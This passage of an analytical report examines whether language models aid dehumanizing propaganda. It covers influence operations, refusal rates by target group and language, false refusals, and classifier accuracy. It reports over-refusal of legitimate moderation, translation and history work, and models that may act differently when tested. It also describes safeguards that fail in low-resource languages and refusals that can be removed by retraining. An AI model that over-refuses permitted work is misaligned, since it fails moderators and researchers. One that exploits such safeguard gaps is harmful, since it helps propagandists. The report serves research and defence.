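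In October 2026 OpenAI banned accounts behind a Russian operation in Latin America, the first it had disrupted that it rated Category 5. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to a superior, and that in most cases OpenAI did not see them using it to create campaign material. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that they did use it to make fake leaked documents. But the operation fooled people by hiring real researchers for its sham research centre. These local employees apparently produced much of what the centre published, and had no idea that they were working for Russians.

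Other operators have tried to automate running fake accounts. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes users who invented American and Chinese immigrant personas and asked for code to log in automatically and manage interactions on several platforms. Myanmar's military probably needed the most people for this task, though a request for code doesn't show how much labour the code saved.

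These reports should be read with some caution. Each company sees only what people do on its own systems, and Anthropic describes the cases it publishes as notable and novel, not typical of misuse. Much of the evidence about results comes from operators' messages to their bosses, and the operators had good reason to boast. A company that sells a language model also has an incentive to report that the model's text made little difference.

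### AI-made hate that people have documented

None of the operations above aimed to get a minority killed. One of the more detailed counts of AI-generated hatred toward a particular group is *AI-Generated Antisemitism*, by CyberWell, an organization that monitors antisemitism online. CyberWell collected 307 AI-generated posts from TikTok, YouTube, X and Meta's platforms, dated between January 2025 and February 2026. A third portrayed Jews as greedy or obsessed with money, and about a fifth contained violent rhetoric in response to events. Together the posts had more than 30 million views, an average of nearly 100,000 each.

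Engagement varied widely around the average. Instagram had a quarter of the posts but nearly two-thirds of the engagement. The platforms eventually removed 63.5% of the posts, with rates ranging from 20% on X to 88% on TikTok. Even so, posts that glorified or incited violence often stayed up long enough to collect hundreds of thousands of views. Almost all the posts dated from June 2025 or later, which CyberWell interprets as a sharp rise. That may be right, but staff chose the posts rather than sampling at random, so part of the apparent rise could come from when and where they looked.

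This shows only that the material circulated. Nobody knows how many viewers were persuaded, amused or disgusted, and the count doesn't link any post to an attack. It also can't show how much of this material people spread about Muslims in India, or about ethnic groups in Sudan and Ethiopia, where recent mass killing would make the same content far more dangerous.

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, produced hateful text that reached people without an outside propagandist to distribute it. In May 2025 it began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, as Velez and colleagues recount. In July it briefly called itself "MechaHitler", an episode that the journal Digital Hate Review mentions in its first issue. The South African claims are more instructive because, although they compared nobody to an animal,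 they presented white people as targets of extermination, which is close to what Neilsen means by toxification. Here too, there is evidence that people saw the text but none that violence followed.

Czerwinsky and Macdonald's study of four kinds of extremist movement, described in VOX-Pol's *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (2026), found that they use image generators in different ways. Supporters of the Islamic State avoided gore and human faces and favoured lions and horsemen. People on the extreme right put the man who murdered worshippers at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, into cute or comic scenes, and some such posts drew thousands of reactions on TikTok. Czerwinsky and Macdonald warn that much AI-made extremist content falls below the thresholds at which platforms act. They also list several recent attacks in which AI played a part, but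 a lone attacker consulting a chatbot is a different problem from a campaign that wins a population's consent.

Such content works without fooling anyone. *Generative Propaganda*, an interview study with the same title as the work on DC Weekly, found that influencers and political consultants in India often made their use of AI obvious, partly because they wanted to persuade people rather than deceive them and partly to reduce legal risk. When a Nazi newspaper printed a drawing of a worm with a Jewish face, readers knew it was not a photograph. Labeling images as AI-generated would therefore do little to reduce the effect of the modern equivalent.

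### The case that text was never the limit

There is a strong sceptical argument that the people who organized mass killing in Rwanda and Myanmar already had as much text as they could use, much of it built on images their audiences had known for years. On this view, having forty versions of each script would not have made RTLM more dangerous.

The organizers needed an audience, and language models are bad at supplying one. When OpenAI compared AI-written posts from a single batch, some had tens of thousands of views and others almost none, and the popularity of the account that posted them seemed to explain the difference. Graphika found the same pattern in Myanmar with an identical photo montage. Language models may even make an audience harder to find, because every propagandist can use them to produce more text, but people have no more time to read it.

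Earlier campaigns also needed their audience's trust. A new account has none of RTLM's authority, and readers may trust it less if they suspect a machine is writing.

Finally, they needed power. Soldiers burned villages in Rakhine because they had orders, weapons and no fear of punishment. Most of the killing in Rwanda took place within weeks of its start, and it's hard to see how better propaganda could have made it much faster. On this view, people who worry about language models are watching the easiest part of the campaign, while the warning signs are in who controls the transmitters, the army and the courts.

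Language models would probably do little to speed up a campaign by a government that already has a radio network and an army. They might save it some salaries and make its fake accounts harder to trace, but the two historical cases give little reason to think that a shortage of propaganda would have held it back.

### Small groups, minority languages and private conversation

The argument is weaker for people who have none of those things. A handful of extremists can't employ 400 writers, but models write well enough to make them sound like a larger movement. In the expert survey *Is AI-Generated Extremism Credible?*, researchers generated fake Islamic State magazine paragraphs and fake posts from forums for incels, men who blame women for their lack of a sexual partner. Many of these texts confused leading specialists.

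Such a group would still lack an audience, but it might be able to use content to build one. Myanmar's military did this with celebrity news before it turned to spreading hatred. In summer 2025, AI-generated pictures of Nazi concentration camps spread widely on social media. According to Digital Hate Review, their makers apparently only wanted a share of the platforms' payments for popular posts. A group could attract attention the same way and then start posting hatred. Distribution would then be less of a separate obstacle than the sceptic assumes. A small group can't carry out a genocide alone, but it can start a riot if its false report reaches the right town.

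Perpetrators in Rwanda and Myanmar wrote for people who shared their language. But a foreign government or a politician in the capital who wanted to turn one rural minority against another might find nobody willing to write in the local language, and a model could write it for them. The model would probably write less well in a low-resource language, but the platform would also have few people able to read the result. The large persuasion experiments all took place in Britain or the United States, so they don't show how convincing a model would be in such a place.

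Models have persuaded people best in private conversation, which outsiders can't see. Myanmar's military intelligence sent false warnings of attack through Facebook Messenger, but its staff could not stay to answer each frightened reader's questions, as a model could. The University of Copenhagen's *Artificial intelligence may accelerate the path to radicalisation* (2026) describes a theoretical model in which recommendation algorithms, generative AI and networks of automated accounts act on people's psychological vulnerabilities. Its account of how this might radicalise people is reasonable, but it doesn't measure how often that happens.

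The best evidence against this worry is that eight weeks of hidden persuasion achieved so little, but that experiment used a subject that most people seldom think about. During a war, or after a murder that rumour blames on a minority, people would raise the subject themselves many times a day and ask the chatbot what was true. A company or government that controlled a popular chatbot would then have a large audience already discussing the subject openly with it. Velez and colleagues expect open persuasion to drive users away and to be easier to regulate. This is plausible for Americans who can switch to another chatbot, but these checks would offer much less protection in a country where the government runs the only chatbot available and appoints the regulator.

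## Do models refuse to write it, and for which targets and languages?

In tests, language models refuse many requests to write dehumanizing rhetoric, but they refuse more often for some targets than for others, and probably more often in English than in other languages. They also refuse to help some people who are trying to fight such rhetoric. Small groups with no writers and outsiders who can't write the local language have more to gain from a model than a government with its own radio network. Both would struggle to use a commercial model that refused to write dehumanizing rhetoric about any group in any language.

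### How a model comes to refuse

After its first round of training, a model will continue almost any text, including propaganda, because it has learned from text of every kind. Developers then train it on example requests with good replies, including some refusals, and reward it for the replies that human raters prefer. Anthropic has the model do part of this work through a method called Constitutional AI, in which the model criticizes and revises its own responses using a written set of principles (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic also uses that document to produce training examples and rank responses, as Azar (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*.

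Training of this kind makes a model tend to refuse but does not guarantee that it will. The model has to generalize from the requests it was trained on to new ones, so its behaviour is hardest to predict when a request concerns a little-known minority or is in a language the trainers seldom used.

Many developers therefore back up the training with separate filters, and they can also close accounts. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025. That figure covers violations of every kind, so it doesn't show how many of those users were writing propaganda.

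### What the leading developers prohibit

Developers publish usage policies, which set out what customers may do with a product, and model specifications, which describe how the model should respond.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec prohibits its models from generating hateful content about protected groups, including "any language that demeans or dehumanizes" (OpenAI, 2025). The rule has the highest level of authority, so neither users nor companies that build products on the models can override it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list no change to this rule in the updates of December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which apply to customers, prohibit "terrorism or violence, including hate-based violence".

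Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* come closest to the psychologists' idea of dehumanization. They rule out "malicious comparisons to animals" and suggestions that a protected group is "fundamentally evil". The second phrase would cover the Nazi portrayal of Jews as clever and malevolent, which a ban on animal comparisons alone would not. The guidelines also rule out "inaccurate news about ongoing violence", which would often include a false report of an attack by a minority. Google admits that Gemini sometimes breaks these guidelines.

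Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November, prohibits promoting "hateful behavior" and spreading "conspiratorial narratives" aimed at a group, but doesn't list dehumanization by name. It is more specific about the methods that Myanmar's military used, such as running fake personas and distributing content through outlets that only appear independent. According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), the company gathered these rules into one section after finding state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms using its model Claude to run fake accounts and news sites.

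Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lets the company adapt its restrictions in contracts with certain governments if it judges the safeguards adequate, and OpenAI may exempt approved partners case by case. Neither provision is about propaganda, but governments and armies led the campaigns in Germany, Rwanda and Myanmar, so it matters which governments get such contracts and on what terms.

All three companies' policies allow history lessons, and OpenAI explains the limits best. In one of its examples, a user asks for extremist propaganda that calls an ethnic group "parasites" and an explanation of why it is harmful. A good reply quotes one short line from an antisemitic leaflet of the 1930s, labels it as propaganda and explains how it dehumanizes people. A reply that gives the same line with only its date breaks the rules. Google considers educational and documentary purposes but gives no example.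 Anthropic's policy states no exception for teaching, but a history lesson doesn't incite or promote hatred, which is what the policy prohibits.

OpenAI also tells its models to translate, summarize or classify hateful text a user supplies, as long as they add nothing hateful. It reasons that someone who already has the text gains little when a model transforms it, and it mentions content moderation as a legitimate use. This reasoning is weaker for propaganda than for most dangerous material, because a leaflet in English can do little harm in a village where nobody reads English, and translation is one of the tasks an outsider is least able to do alone. But a ban on translating hateful text would also prevent prosecutors from using the models to translate evidence.

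Outside researchers may need permission to check whether models follow these rules. OpenAI prohibits "unsolicited safety testing", and Anthropic requires authorization for deliberately bypassing its safeguards to obtain harmful output.

### Which groups the refusals protect

Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) tested whether models refuse equally often for different targets in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*. They took 800 requests for demeaning text from an existing, mostly synthetic dataset and turned each into a template with a blank for the group's name. One template asked for a blog post arguing that the group did not deserve good education and health care. They filled the blanks with 21 nationalities, ten religions, five genders and five sexual orientations, and gave the resulting 32,800 prompts, all in English, to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. Prompts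 from the same template differ only in the group's name, so any consistent difference in refusals must come from the name.

The models turned down most of the requests, whoever the target was. A search for standard refusal phrases was enough to identify about 72% of the replies as full refusals. The rates still varied by group:

| | Refused most often | Refused least often |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Mexicans | Americans, Canadians, French |
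| Religion | Jews, Muslims | Taoists |
| Gender | Transgender men and women | Men, women |

Only GPT-4o's differences between genders were not statistically significant. Khorramrouz and Levy also tested 24 combined identities. Combining an often-refused identity with a rarely refused one usually led to about as many refusals as the often-refused identity alone, so a single sensitive word in the request may have been enough to trigger a refusal.

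Some of this unevenness is defensible. Greater caution about Jews than about Canadians makes sense because propaganda against Jews, unlike propaganda against Canadians, has led to mass killing. But the developers' rules cover every protected group, so a model that writes the essay about Canadians still breaks them.

For mass violence, the worrying cases are minorities that the model's developers never thought about. Khorramrouz and Levy's results on such groups are mixed. Taoists may get so few refusals because people seldom discuss hatred of Taoists in English, in which case other little-known groups would probably get few refusals too. But Ethiopians were among the nationalities with the most refusals in both Llama and Gemini, as were Congolese in Llama. Nationality is the wrong category for most of these conflicts, because victims and killers usually come from the same country. A model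 that refuses to demean "Ethiopians" might still demean Tigrayans, and one that refuses to demean "Muslims" might still demean the Rohingya, especially if the request calls them migrants from Bangladesh.

These models are now out of date. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, and its successors may treat groups more evenly. Measured refusal rates can also overstate how often models refuse in ordinary use, if models refuse more when they detect that they are being tested.

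### English and Swahili

GPT-5.2, a newer model, still refused more often for some groups than for others, and more often in English than in Swahili. Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash the same 4,900 prompts in both languages. GPT-5.2 refused 169 of the English prompts (3.4%) and none of the Swahili ones. Gemini refused none in either language.

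Each prompt was the start of a sentence, such as one about what members of some group are "known for", and the model had to finish it in a few words. None asked for propaganda, and a harmless ending was always possible, so Zhang and colleagues count the 169 refusals as false, meaning the model should have carried out the requests. On these prompts, GPT-5.2 therefore behaved better in Swahili than in English.

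If GPT-5.2 had refused because of what the sentences meant, it should have refused some of the Swahili versions too. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it was probably reacting to English words. This is worrying because it might then also fail to refuse a real request for propaganda in Swahili, though they did not test this. They cite a 2023 experiment by Yong and colleagues that did use harmful requests, in which GPT-4's safeguards failed nearly 80% of the time in low-resource languages. GPT-4 is much older, so current models may fail at a different rate.

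Poor translation could explain part of the gap. Zhang and colleagues used Google Translate, and native speakers later found awkward phrasing and mistranslated group names, so GPT-5.2 may not have recognized some of the groups.

More than 60% of the English refusals concerned race or ethnicity. The paper gives refusal rates of 17.8% for "Black person", 11.8% for "Asian person" and 8.9% for "Jewish person", but these can't be right if each name appeared in 50 prompts, as the design implies. The percentages do match shares of the 169 refusals (30, 20 and 15). If that is what they are, GPT-5.2 refused 30 of its 50 English prompts about Black people, or 60%.

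GPT-5.2's sentences about race also contained more stereotypes in Swahili (51.2%) than in English (39.2%). The refusals may account for most of this gap, because a refusal contains no stereotype. The published statistics imply 600 prompts about race in each language. Leaving out the 104 that GPT-5.2 refused in English would raise the English figure to about 47%.

Swahili has more than 100 million speakers, but it makes up only 0.01% of Common Crawl, a collection of web pages that developers use to train models. English makes up 42.6%. Zhang and colleagues expect safeguards to be even weaker in languages with less text. That is a reasonable guess for Kinyarwanda, but only tests using harmful requests translated by native speakers could confirm it for Kinyarwanda, Burmese or Amharic. Arabic is harder to predict because Standard Arabic has plenty of digital text, while many dialects have little.

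A model that refuses less in a low-resource language may also write less effective propaganda in it. Among Gemini's sentences that contained stereotypes, 40% of those in Swahili were neutral in tone, compared with 20% of those in English. Zhang and colleagues think Gemini's weaker command of Swahili may have made its writing blander.

### What it costs to refuse too much

*Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (Im, Yuan and Färber, 2026) tested whether nine models would rewrite hateful or offensive posts to remove the toxicity but keep the meaning. The posts came from three English datasets totalling about 47,000 posts. Refusal rates ranged from 2.7%, for Qwen3 30B on one dataset, to 32.5%, for Mixtral on another. These rates include replies that did the task but added a lecture, so some "refusals" still contained a usable text. Most of the models were small or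 old, so 32.5% should not be taken as typical of today's leading products.

Refusal rates depended as much on the choice of posts as on the choice of model. Mixtral had the lowest refusal rate of any model on one dataset (3.7%) and the highest on another (32.5%). The second dataset names far more social groups, and Im and colleagues think the names made the requests look more harmful than they were. Swear words mattered less, and only about a fifth of the refused posts in that dataset contained any.

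Im and colleagues divided each subject's share of the refused posts by its share of all posts, so a ratio above 1 means that the models refused posts on that subject more often than average. The ratio was 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion and 1.36 for political ideology, but only 0.81 for gender. The Genocide Convention protects national, ethnic, racial and religious groups, so the models were especially reluctant to help with the kinds of hatred most relevant to genocide. They refused less often in most of the other languages tested (French, German, Spanish, Chinese and Korean). Together with the Swahili result, this suggests that models are most cautious in English, whether or not the request is harmful.

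If a moderator sent a model 10,000 posts, it would refuse 270 at the lowest of these rates and 3,250 at the highest. A person would then have to read those posts, which are likely to be among the worst because the models mostly refused posts that were more toxic than average.

For a historian, this pattern could be worse than losing posts at random. A language model could help translate the many RTLM broadcasts available only in Kinyarwanda. But if it left out the most extreme passages, a count of dehumanizing words would be too low in the months when the broadcasts were worst. A historian who didn't notice might conclude that the language had become milder.

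Prosecutors need complete, literal translations because a softened version would be useless as evidence. A teacher showing a class how propaganda works needs a real example rather than a general warning about hatred. OpenAI's rules are supposed to protect these uses. Im and colleagues tested only rewriting, so their results don't show how often models refuse to translate or explain such material.

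### Requests that contain nothing hateful

Models refuse most readily when a request names a group and insults it. Much of the most dangerous speech in Rwanda and Myanmar used euphemisms, such as RTLM's "go to work", or false warnings that sounded like concern for people's safety, without naming or insulting a group.

Suppose someone asks a model to turn notes about a murder into a short news report, and the notes identify the suspect as a member of a minority. The request could come from a local journalist covering a real murder or a propagandist who invented one. The model often can't check whether the murder happened, particularly if no newspaper in the district publishes online. If it refused every such request, journalists couldn't use it to report these crimes.

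OpenAI's models should assume good intentions when a user's purpose is unclear, unless another rule forbids the content, and should never ask about intent in order to decide whether to refuse. Asking would achieve little, since a propagandist can lie. But the policy means that a propagandist who hides their purpose well will get the same help as an honest journalist.

Grievances are hard to write refusal rules for because complaining about another group's land or political influence can be ordinary politics. OpenAI's models may write persuasive political material for a broad audience, but not material designed to manipulate a particular demographic group. This distinction works poorly where one group is a large majority. Hutus made up most of Rwanda's population, so a speech addressed to the general public would have reached them anyway.

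Claims of self-defence are even harder for models to handle, because some of them are true. A Tutsi who warned relatives in April 1994 that their neighbours were planning to kill them would have been right. A model that refused every request to write "they are coming to kill us" would fail people in real danger, but helping with every such request would spread the kind of rumours that have started massacres.

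A company that monitors accounts has more evidence than its model does. Dozens of versions of one murder report, each set in a different town, would be hard to explain innocently, even though a single report proves nothing. OpenAI acknowledges that many violations depend on "how content is used after it is generated" and says it deals with them mainly at the level of the whole system.

### Open-weight models

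Filters and account bans don't apply to a model that somebody has downloaded, but the refusals it learned in training remain at first. Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, refused requests in Khorramrouz and Levy's experiment, as the commercial models did. Whoever runs the model can weaken those refusals by training it further. OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025 for teams that want to run and customize models on their own equipment.

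Open-weight models don't have to match the best commercial ones to be useful for propaganda. In 2023, DC Weekly's operators produced propaganda with a language model far weaker than today's open-weight models, and in the British experiments extra training made a small open-weight model persuasive. Refusals by commercial models will therefore do little to stop a well-organized group that works in English. They are more likely to stop people who lack the skill or patience to run a model themselves.

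Refusals by commercial models could matter more in a language such as Kinyarwanda if open-weight models write it badly, because a foreign propagandist might then have no good alternative. Developers therefore have a strong reason to test whether their models refuse in low-resource languages.

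## Can models recognise dehumanizing language?

Refusals don't stop propaganda that people write themselves or generate with a model that someone has retrained not to refuse. Somebody has to recognize that material after it appears. Language models can identify crude animal comparisons in short English posts, but they are much worse at distinguishing dehumanization from other abuse, and researchers have hardly tested them on anything like an RTLM broadcast.

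### Measuring the vermin metaphor

Early computational work on dehumanization compared words, because no program could reliably judge a whole passage. Mendelsohn, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky (2020), in *A framework for the computational linguistic analysis of dehumanization*, studied how the New York Times wrote about gay people and other sexual minorities between 1986 and 2015. They split dehumanization into four parts that a program could measure:

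- Negative evaluation: how unpleasant the words near the group's name are, according to a dictionary that scores 20,000 words.
- Denial of agency: how often the group is the subject of verbs that suggest control, such as "search", compared with verbs such as "wait".
- Moral disgust: how closely the newspaper associates the group with words like "sin" and "pervert".
- Vermin metaphor: how closely it associates the group with words like "rats" and "cockroaches".

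For disgust and vermin they used word vectors. A program reads a large body of text and gives each word a list of numbers, its vector, adjusting the numbers until words that occur in similar surroundings have similar vectors. Mendelsohn and colleagues did this for each year of the newspaper. They averaged the vectors of words such as "vermin", "rodents", "termites" and "bedbugs", giving more weight to the common ones, and compared the average with the vector for the group's name. The measure is cosine similarity:

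cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in the two vectors. The bottom is the product of the vectors' lengths. The answer is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Suppose each vector had only two numbers, with "rats" at (2, 5) and "cockroaches" at (4, 3). If both words are equally common, the vermin vector is their average, (3, 4), which has length 5. If a group's name is at (4, 3) in one year, its similarity to the vermin vector is (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 0.96. If the name is at (5, 0) ten years later, the similarity falls to 15/25 = 0.60. Real vectors have many more numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

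This method can detect the metaphor even when journalists don't state it, for example when they write that people "scurry" rather than hurry. In thirty years, only three paragraphs about these minorities explicitly mentioned the comparison with vermin, and all three criticised it, so a keyword search would have found nothing useful. The vector for "gay" moved away from both vermin and disgust over the period, while "homosexual" showed no significant change.

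But a word's vector reflects the words around it, whatever the writer's attitude. In 1999, "gay" had more unpleasant neighbours than in almost any other year, because the newspaper was reporting the murder of Matthew Shepard, a gay student in Wyoming who was killed in October 1998. Anyone monitoring rhetoric with this measure could mistake sympathetic coverage of an attack on a minority for rising hostility towards that minority. The method also needs a large body of text to produce one number, so it can't be used to judge a single post.

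### Four models and 906 dehumanizing posts

A language model can judge a single post if someone gives it the text and a question. The most detailed test of this is by Saffari, Shafiei and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Hate Speech*, whose final version appeared in 2025. They used a public collection of about 41,000 English entries sorted by type of hate, of which 906 carried the label "dehumanization". They made two tests from these:

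- In the general test, they mixed the 906 with 906 random others. Of these, 492 weren't hateful at all and 414 were hateful in some other way.
- In the harder test, all of the other 906 were hateful. Most were insults, and the rest were veiled hostility, threats or praise for hateful groups.

They gave four models three kinds of instruction. With the simplest, the model had to answer yes or no to whether the post dehumanized each group it mentioned. With the second, it was given five examples of dehumanizing posts and had to choose between "blatant", "subtle" and "none". The third was the same but also required a short explanation. The table shows accuracy, the percentage of posts that a model labelled correctly, with the general test first and the harder test second. In the two columns for instructions with examples, only "blatant" answers count as dehumanizing. Guessing would score 50%.

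| | No examples | Five examples | Five examples plus explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.8 / 54.2 | 83.3 / 78.4 | 84.6 / 76.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.0 / 55.2 | 72.7 / 68.4 | 70.0 / 64.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 67.4 / 57.8 | 54.7 / 54.2 | 57.9 / 57.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 50.3 / 49.5 | 50.0 / 49.2 | 48.9 / 48.8 |

Accuracy doesn't show which mistakes a model makes. The published scores imply that in the harder test, Claude with five examples flagged 833 of the 906 dehumanizing posts and wrongly flagged 318 of the others. Its *recall*, the share of dehumanizing posts that it found, was therefore 833/906, or 92%. Its *precision*, the share of its flags that were right, was 833/1,151, or 72%. The F1 score combines the two:

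F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This comes to 0.81. F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, but it can still mislead. When given no examples, Claude flagged about 875 of the dehumanizing posts and about 799 of the others, so it was treating nearly all hatred as dehumanization. Its F1 was still 0.68, just above the 0.67 that a program would have scored by flagging every post.

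Examples seem to have greatly improved Claude's accuracy. *Detecting Hate Speech with GPT-3* (Chiu, Collins and Alexander, 2021) reports a similar effect in a much older model, which recognized sexist or racist text with 55% to 67% accuracy when given one example or none, and up to 85% when given several. But when Saffari and colleagues added examples to Claude's instructions, they also let it answer "subtle". If "subtle" answers count as dehumanizing too, Claude's accuracy with five examples falls to 53.9%, no better than without any. The gain therefore depended on letting Claude label doubtful cases "subtle" and then ignoring those answers. It also depended on which examples the researchers chose, since a different set of five gave 71.5% accuracy instead of 78.4%.

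When given no examples, GPT-4.1-mini flagged about 70% of the dehumanizing posts in the general test, but also about 70% of the other posts, more than half of which contained no hate. It did far better when Saffari and colleagues asked it to choose among six labels, with 89% precision and 55% recall. Those figures seem to refer to the dehumanization label. A model unable to recognize dehumanization could not have done so well, so the earlier result may be due to the wording of the yes-or-no task or a fault in processing the answers.

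Saffari and colleagues also adapted Mendelsohn and colleagues' four measures to single posts. None exceeded 55.1% accuracy on either test, which isn't surprising because the measures were designed to analyse whole years of a newspaper.

### Which groups the models misjudge

Claude and Mistral both tended to mislabel ordinary insults in posts about gay men, Chinese people and trans people as dehumanization, and Mistral did this much more. Mistral most often missed dehumanizing posts about refugees and South Asians, while Claude more often missed those about immigrants and lesbians.

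For mass violence, the misses are more worrying than the over-flagging. Myanmar's military described the Rohingya as foreigners from Bangladesh, so a classifier that is weak on refugees and immigrants might be weak on this kind of campaign. But the evidence for these gaps is thin. The harder test had only 68 posts about refugees, and Saffari and colleagues tested whether each group's error rate was significantly above zero, which is true of any imperfect classifier and doesn't show that the error rate is higher for one group than another.

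A newer model, GPT-5-mini, also performed better on texts about some groups than others. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) had it judge whether machine-written texts were hateful. Its F1 score was 0.96 for texts about Christians and 0.75 for texts about Asian people.

Claude wrongly labelled 17 of the 36 threats in the harder test as dehumanizing. These errors would do little harm in a warning system, which should flag threats anyway. But they could badly mislead a historian trying to date a rise in dehumanization, because threats tend to increase in wartime and the mislabelled ones would raise the count.

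### Labels that people disagree about

Part of the problem is that the people who label the data often disagree about what is dehumanizing. For *A Dataset for the Detection of Dehumanizing Language*, Engelmann, Trolle and Hardmeier (2024) had two people independently label 918 English passages from film subtitles and political forums. Their agreement on the first 600 passages was 0.48, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After they discussed their disagreements, their agreement on the remaining passages was 0.49. They agreed on only 55 dehumanizing passages, 42% of which were animal metaphors. The best classifier reached an F1 of 0.59.

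Researchers also define dehumanizing language differently. Engelmann and colleagues counted extremely negative remarks about a group, and claims that its members can't think for themselves, as dehumanizing. For *Hateful Messages*, a collection of teenagers' chat messages, Fillies and colleagues (2023) counted a message only if it attributed non-human traits to people. A classifier trained on one of these collections would be marked wrong on many examples from the other because it had learned a different definition.

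This casts some doubt on Claude's worst result. Claude flagged 799 hateful posts as dehumanizing that the dataset's labellers had put in other categories, but its instructions didn't define dehumanization. Many of those flags would have been correct under a definition as broad as Engelmann and colleagues'. Anyone who uses a language model to detect dehumanizing language should at least tell it which definition to apply.

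### Coded language and calls for violence

Engelmann and colleagues also found passages that nobody could label without knowing the background. One called Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, "Newslime", which a reader who had never heard of him would not understand. Claude and Mistral missed similar hints in Saffari and colleagues' test, such as a joke about whether a dog was smarter than a member of some group. RTLM's *gukora* ("to work") is far harder to catch than either example because the word doesn't suggest an insult.

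Antisemitism is a good test of whether models recognise coded language, because so much of it relies on old tropes and allusions. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (Patel, Mehta and Blackburn, 2025) tested eight open-weight models on 11,315 tweets, 17% of which human labellers had judged antisemitic. The highest F1 score was 0.66, from a version of Llama 3.1 that was run 30 times on each tweet, with the majority answer taken as its verdict. The models wrongly flagged quotations, news reports and a typo that turned "likes" into a slur. They did better when instructed to check for sarcasm and to consider whether the writer was promoting antisemitism or warning about it.

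Giving a model more background can help it recognize tropes. Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification*, asked GPT-4o to sort reports of incidents at American universities into types. Adding a short definition of each type raised its F1 score for historical antisemitic tropes from 0.62 to 0.75, and for expressions of a wish to exterminate Jews from 0.57 to 0.74. Definitions helped little with physical actions such as assault, which are easier to recognize from a plain description. However, the reports were summaries written by experts, who usually interpret most of the coded language when they summarize an incident.

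Some hostile writing relies on argument and contains no code words. Becker and colleagues describe *SoftHateBench* (2026) as a test of hostile arguments phrased to stay within platforms' rules. It found that many systems that recognize explicit hatred fail on such arguments. A false atrocity report or a plea for self-defence could easily take this form.

Speech that provokes violence is also harder to detect than hate speech. In *A Community-Centric Perspective for Characterizing and Detecting Anti-Asian Violence-Provoking Speech*, Verma, Grover and colleagues (2024) adapted the Dangerous Speech Project's guidelines to tweets from the Covid-19 pandemic. Asian participants labelled 1,000 tweets, and the researchers trained classifiers on those labels. The best F1 score was 0.89 for hate speech but only 0.69 for violence-provoking speech.

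The gap partly reflects how Verma and colleagues chose the tweets. An earlier program had picked all 1,000 as likely to provoke violence, but only about 30% of a sample the researchers checked did, so the classifiers had to separate real cases from close lookalikes. The participants also agreed less about provocation than about hatred. Even so, the provocation result matters more for mass violence than any hate speech score, because it is closest to what Benesch means by dangerous speech. *Understanding and Detecting Dangerous Speech in Social Media* (Alshehri, Nagoudi and Abdul-Mageed, 2020) had used that term for a classifier with an average F1 of 0.60, but the study concentrated on physical threats, which leaves out most of what Benesch describes.

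### What happens in an ordinary feed

Half of the posts in Saffari and colleagues' tests were dehumanizing, but the proportion on a real platform is tiny. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets in eight languages, sampled to represent a full day on Twitter in September 2022. On average, 0.29% were hateful and 0.025% were both hateful and violent.

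No classifier achieved both high precision and high recall on these tweets. GPT-5.1, released in late 2025, found most of the hateful tweets but also flagged many harmless ones. Specialized classifiers often confused hatred with ordinary swearing and with tweets that quoted hateful remarks to discuss them.

But the specialized classifiers ranked tweets well. About half of all hateful tweets were among the 3.2% they scored highest. If 290 of 100,000 tweets were hateful, a person who read only the top 3,200 would find roughly 145 of them, or one in every 22 tweets read, compared with one in 345 when reading at random. Classifiers are therefore useful for deciding what people should read first, even though their flags are too unreliable to act on without a human check.

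GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini are not among the strongest models at the end of 2026, and neither test measured dehumanization separately. Today's best models would probably do better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, but they can't fully solve the problem of precision because people only moderately agree about what counts as hatred.

### When a machine wrote the text

Most classifiers learned from posts that people wrote, and a campaign that used language models might produce different text. *HATEBENCH* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 7,838 texts about 34 identity groups from six language models, labelled 3,641 of them as hateful, and tested eight widely used classifiers on the collection. The best had an F1 of 0.86, so a classifier can recognise much machine-written hatred.

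The classifiers did much worse on text from GPT-4 than on text from the older GPT-3.5. The F1 of Perspective, a Google classifier, fell from 0.88 to 0.62, and OpenAI's own classifier scored only 0.66 on GPT-4's text. Shen and colleagues conclude that classifiers become less effective as the models generating the text improve.

False positives on rude but harmless writing appear to explain much of the drop, which makes it less alarming. In their figures, Perspective's accuracy on harmless texts fell from 82% for GPT-3.5 to 46% for GPT-4, and 53% of GPT-4's harmless texts contained swearing, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's. GPT-4 also used a wider vocabulary, which may have made its hateful texts harder to detect, but a comparison of two models can't establish a trend.

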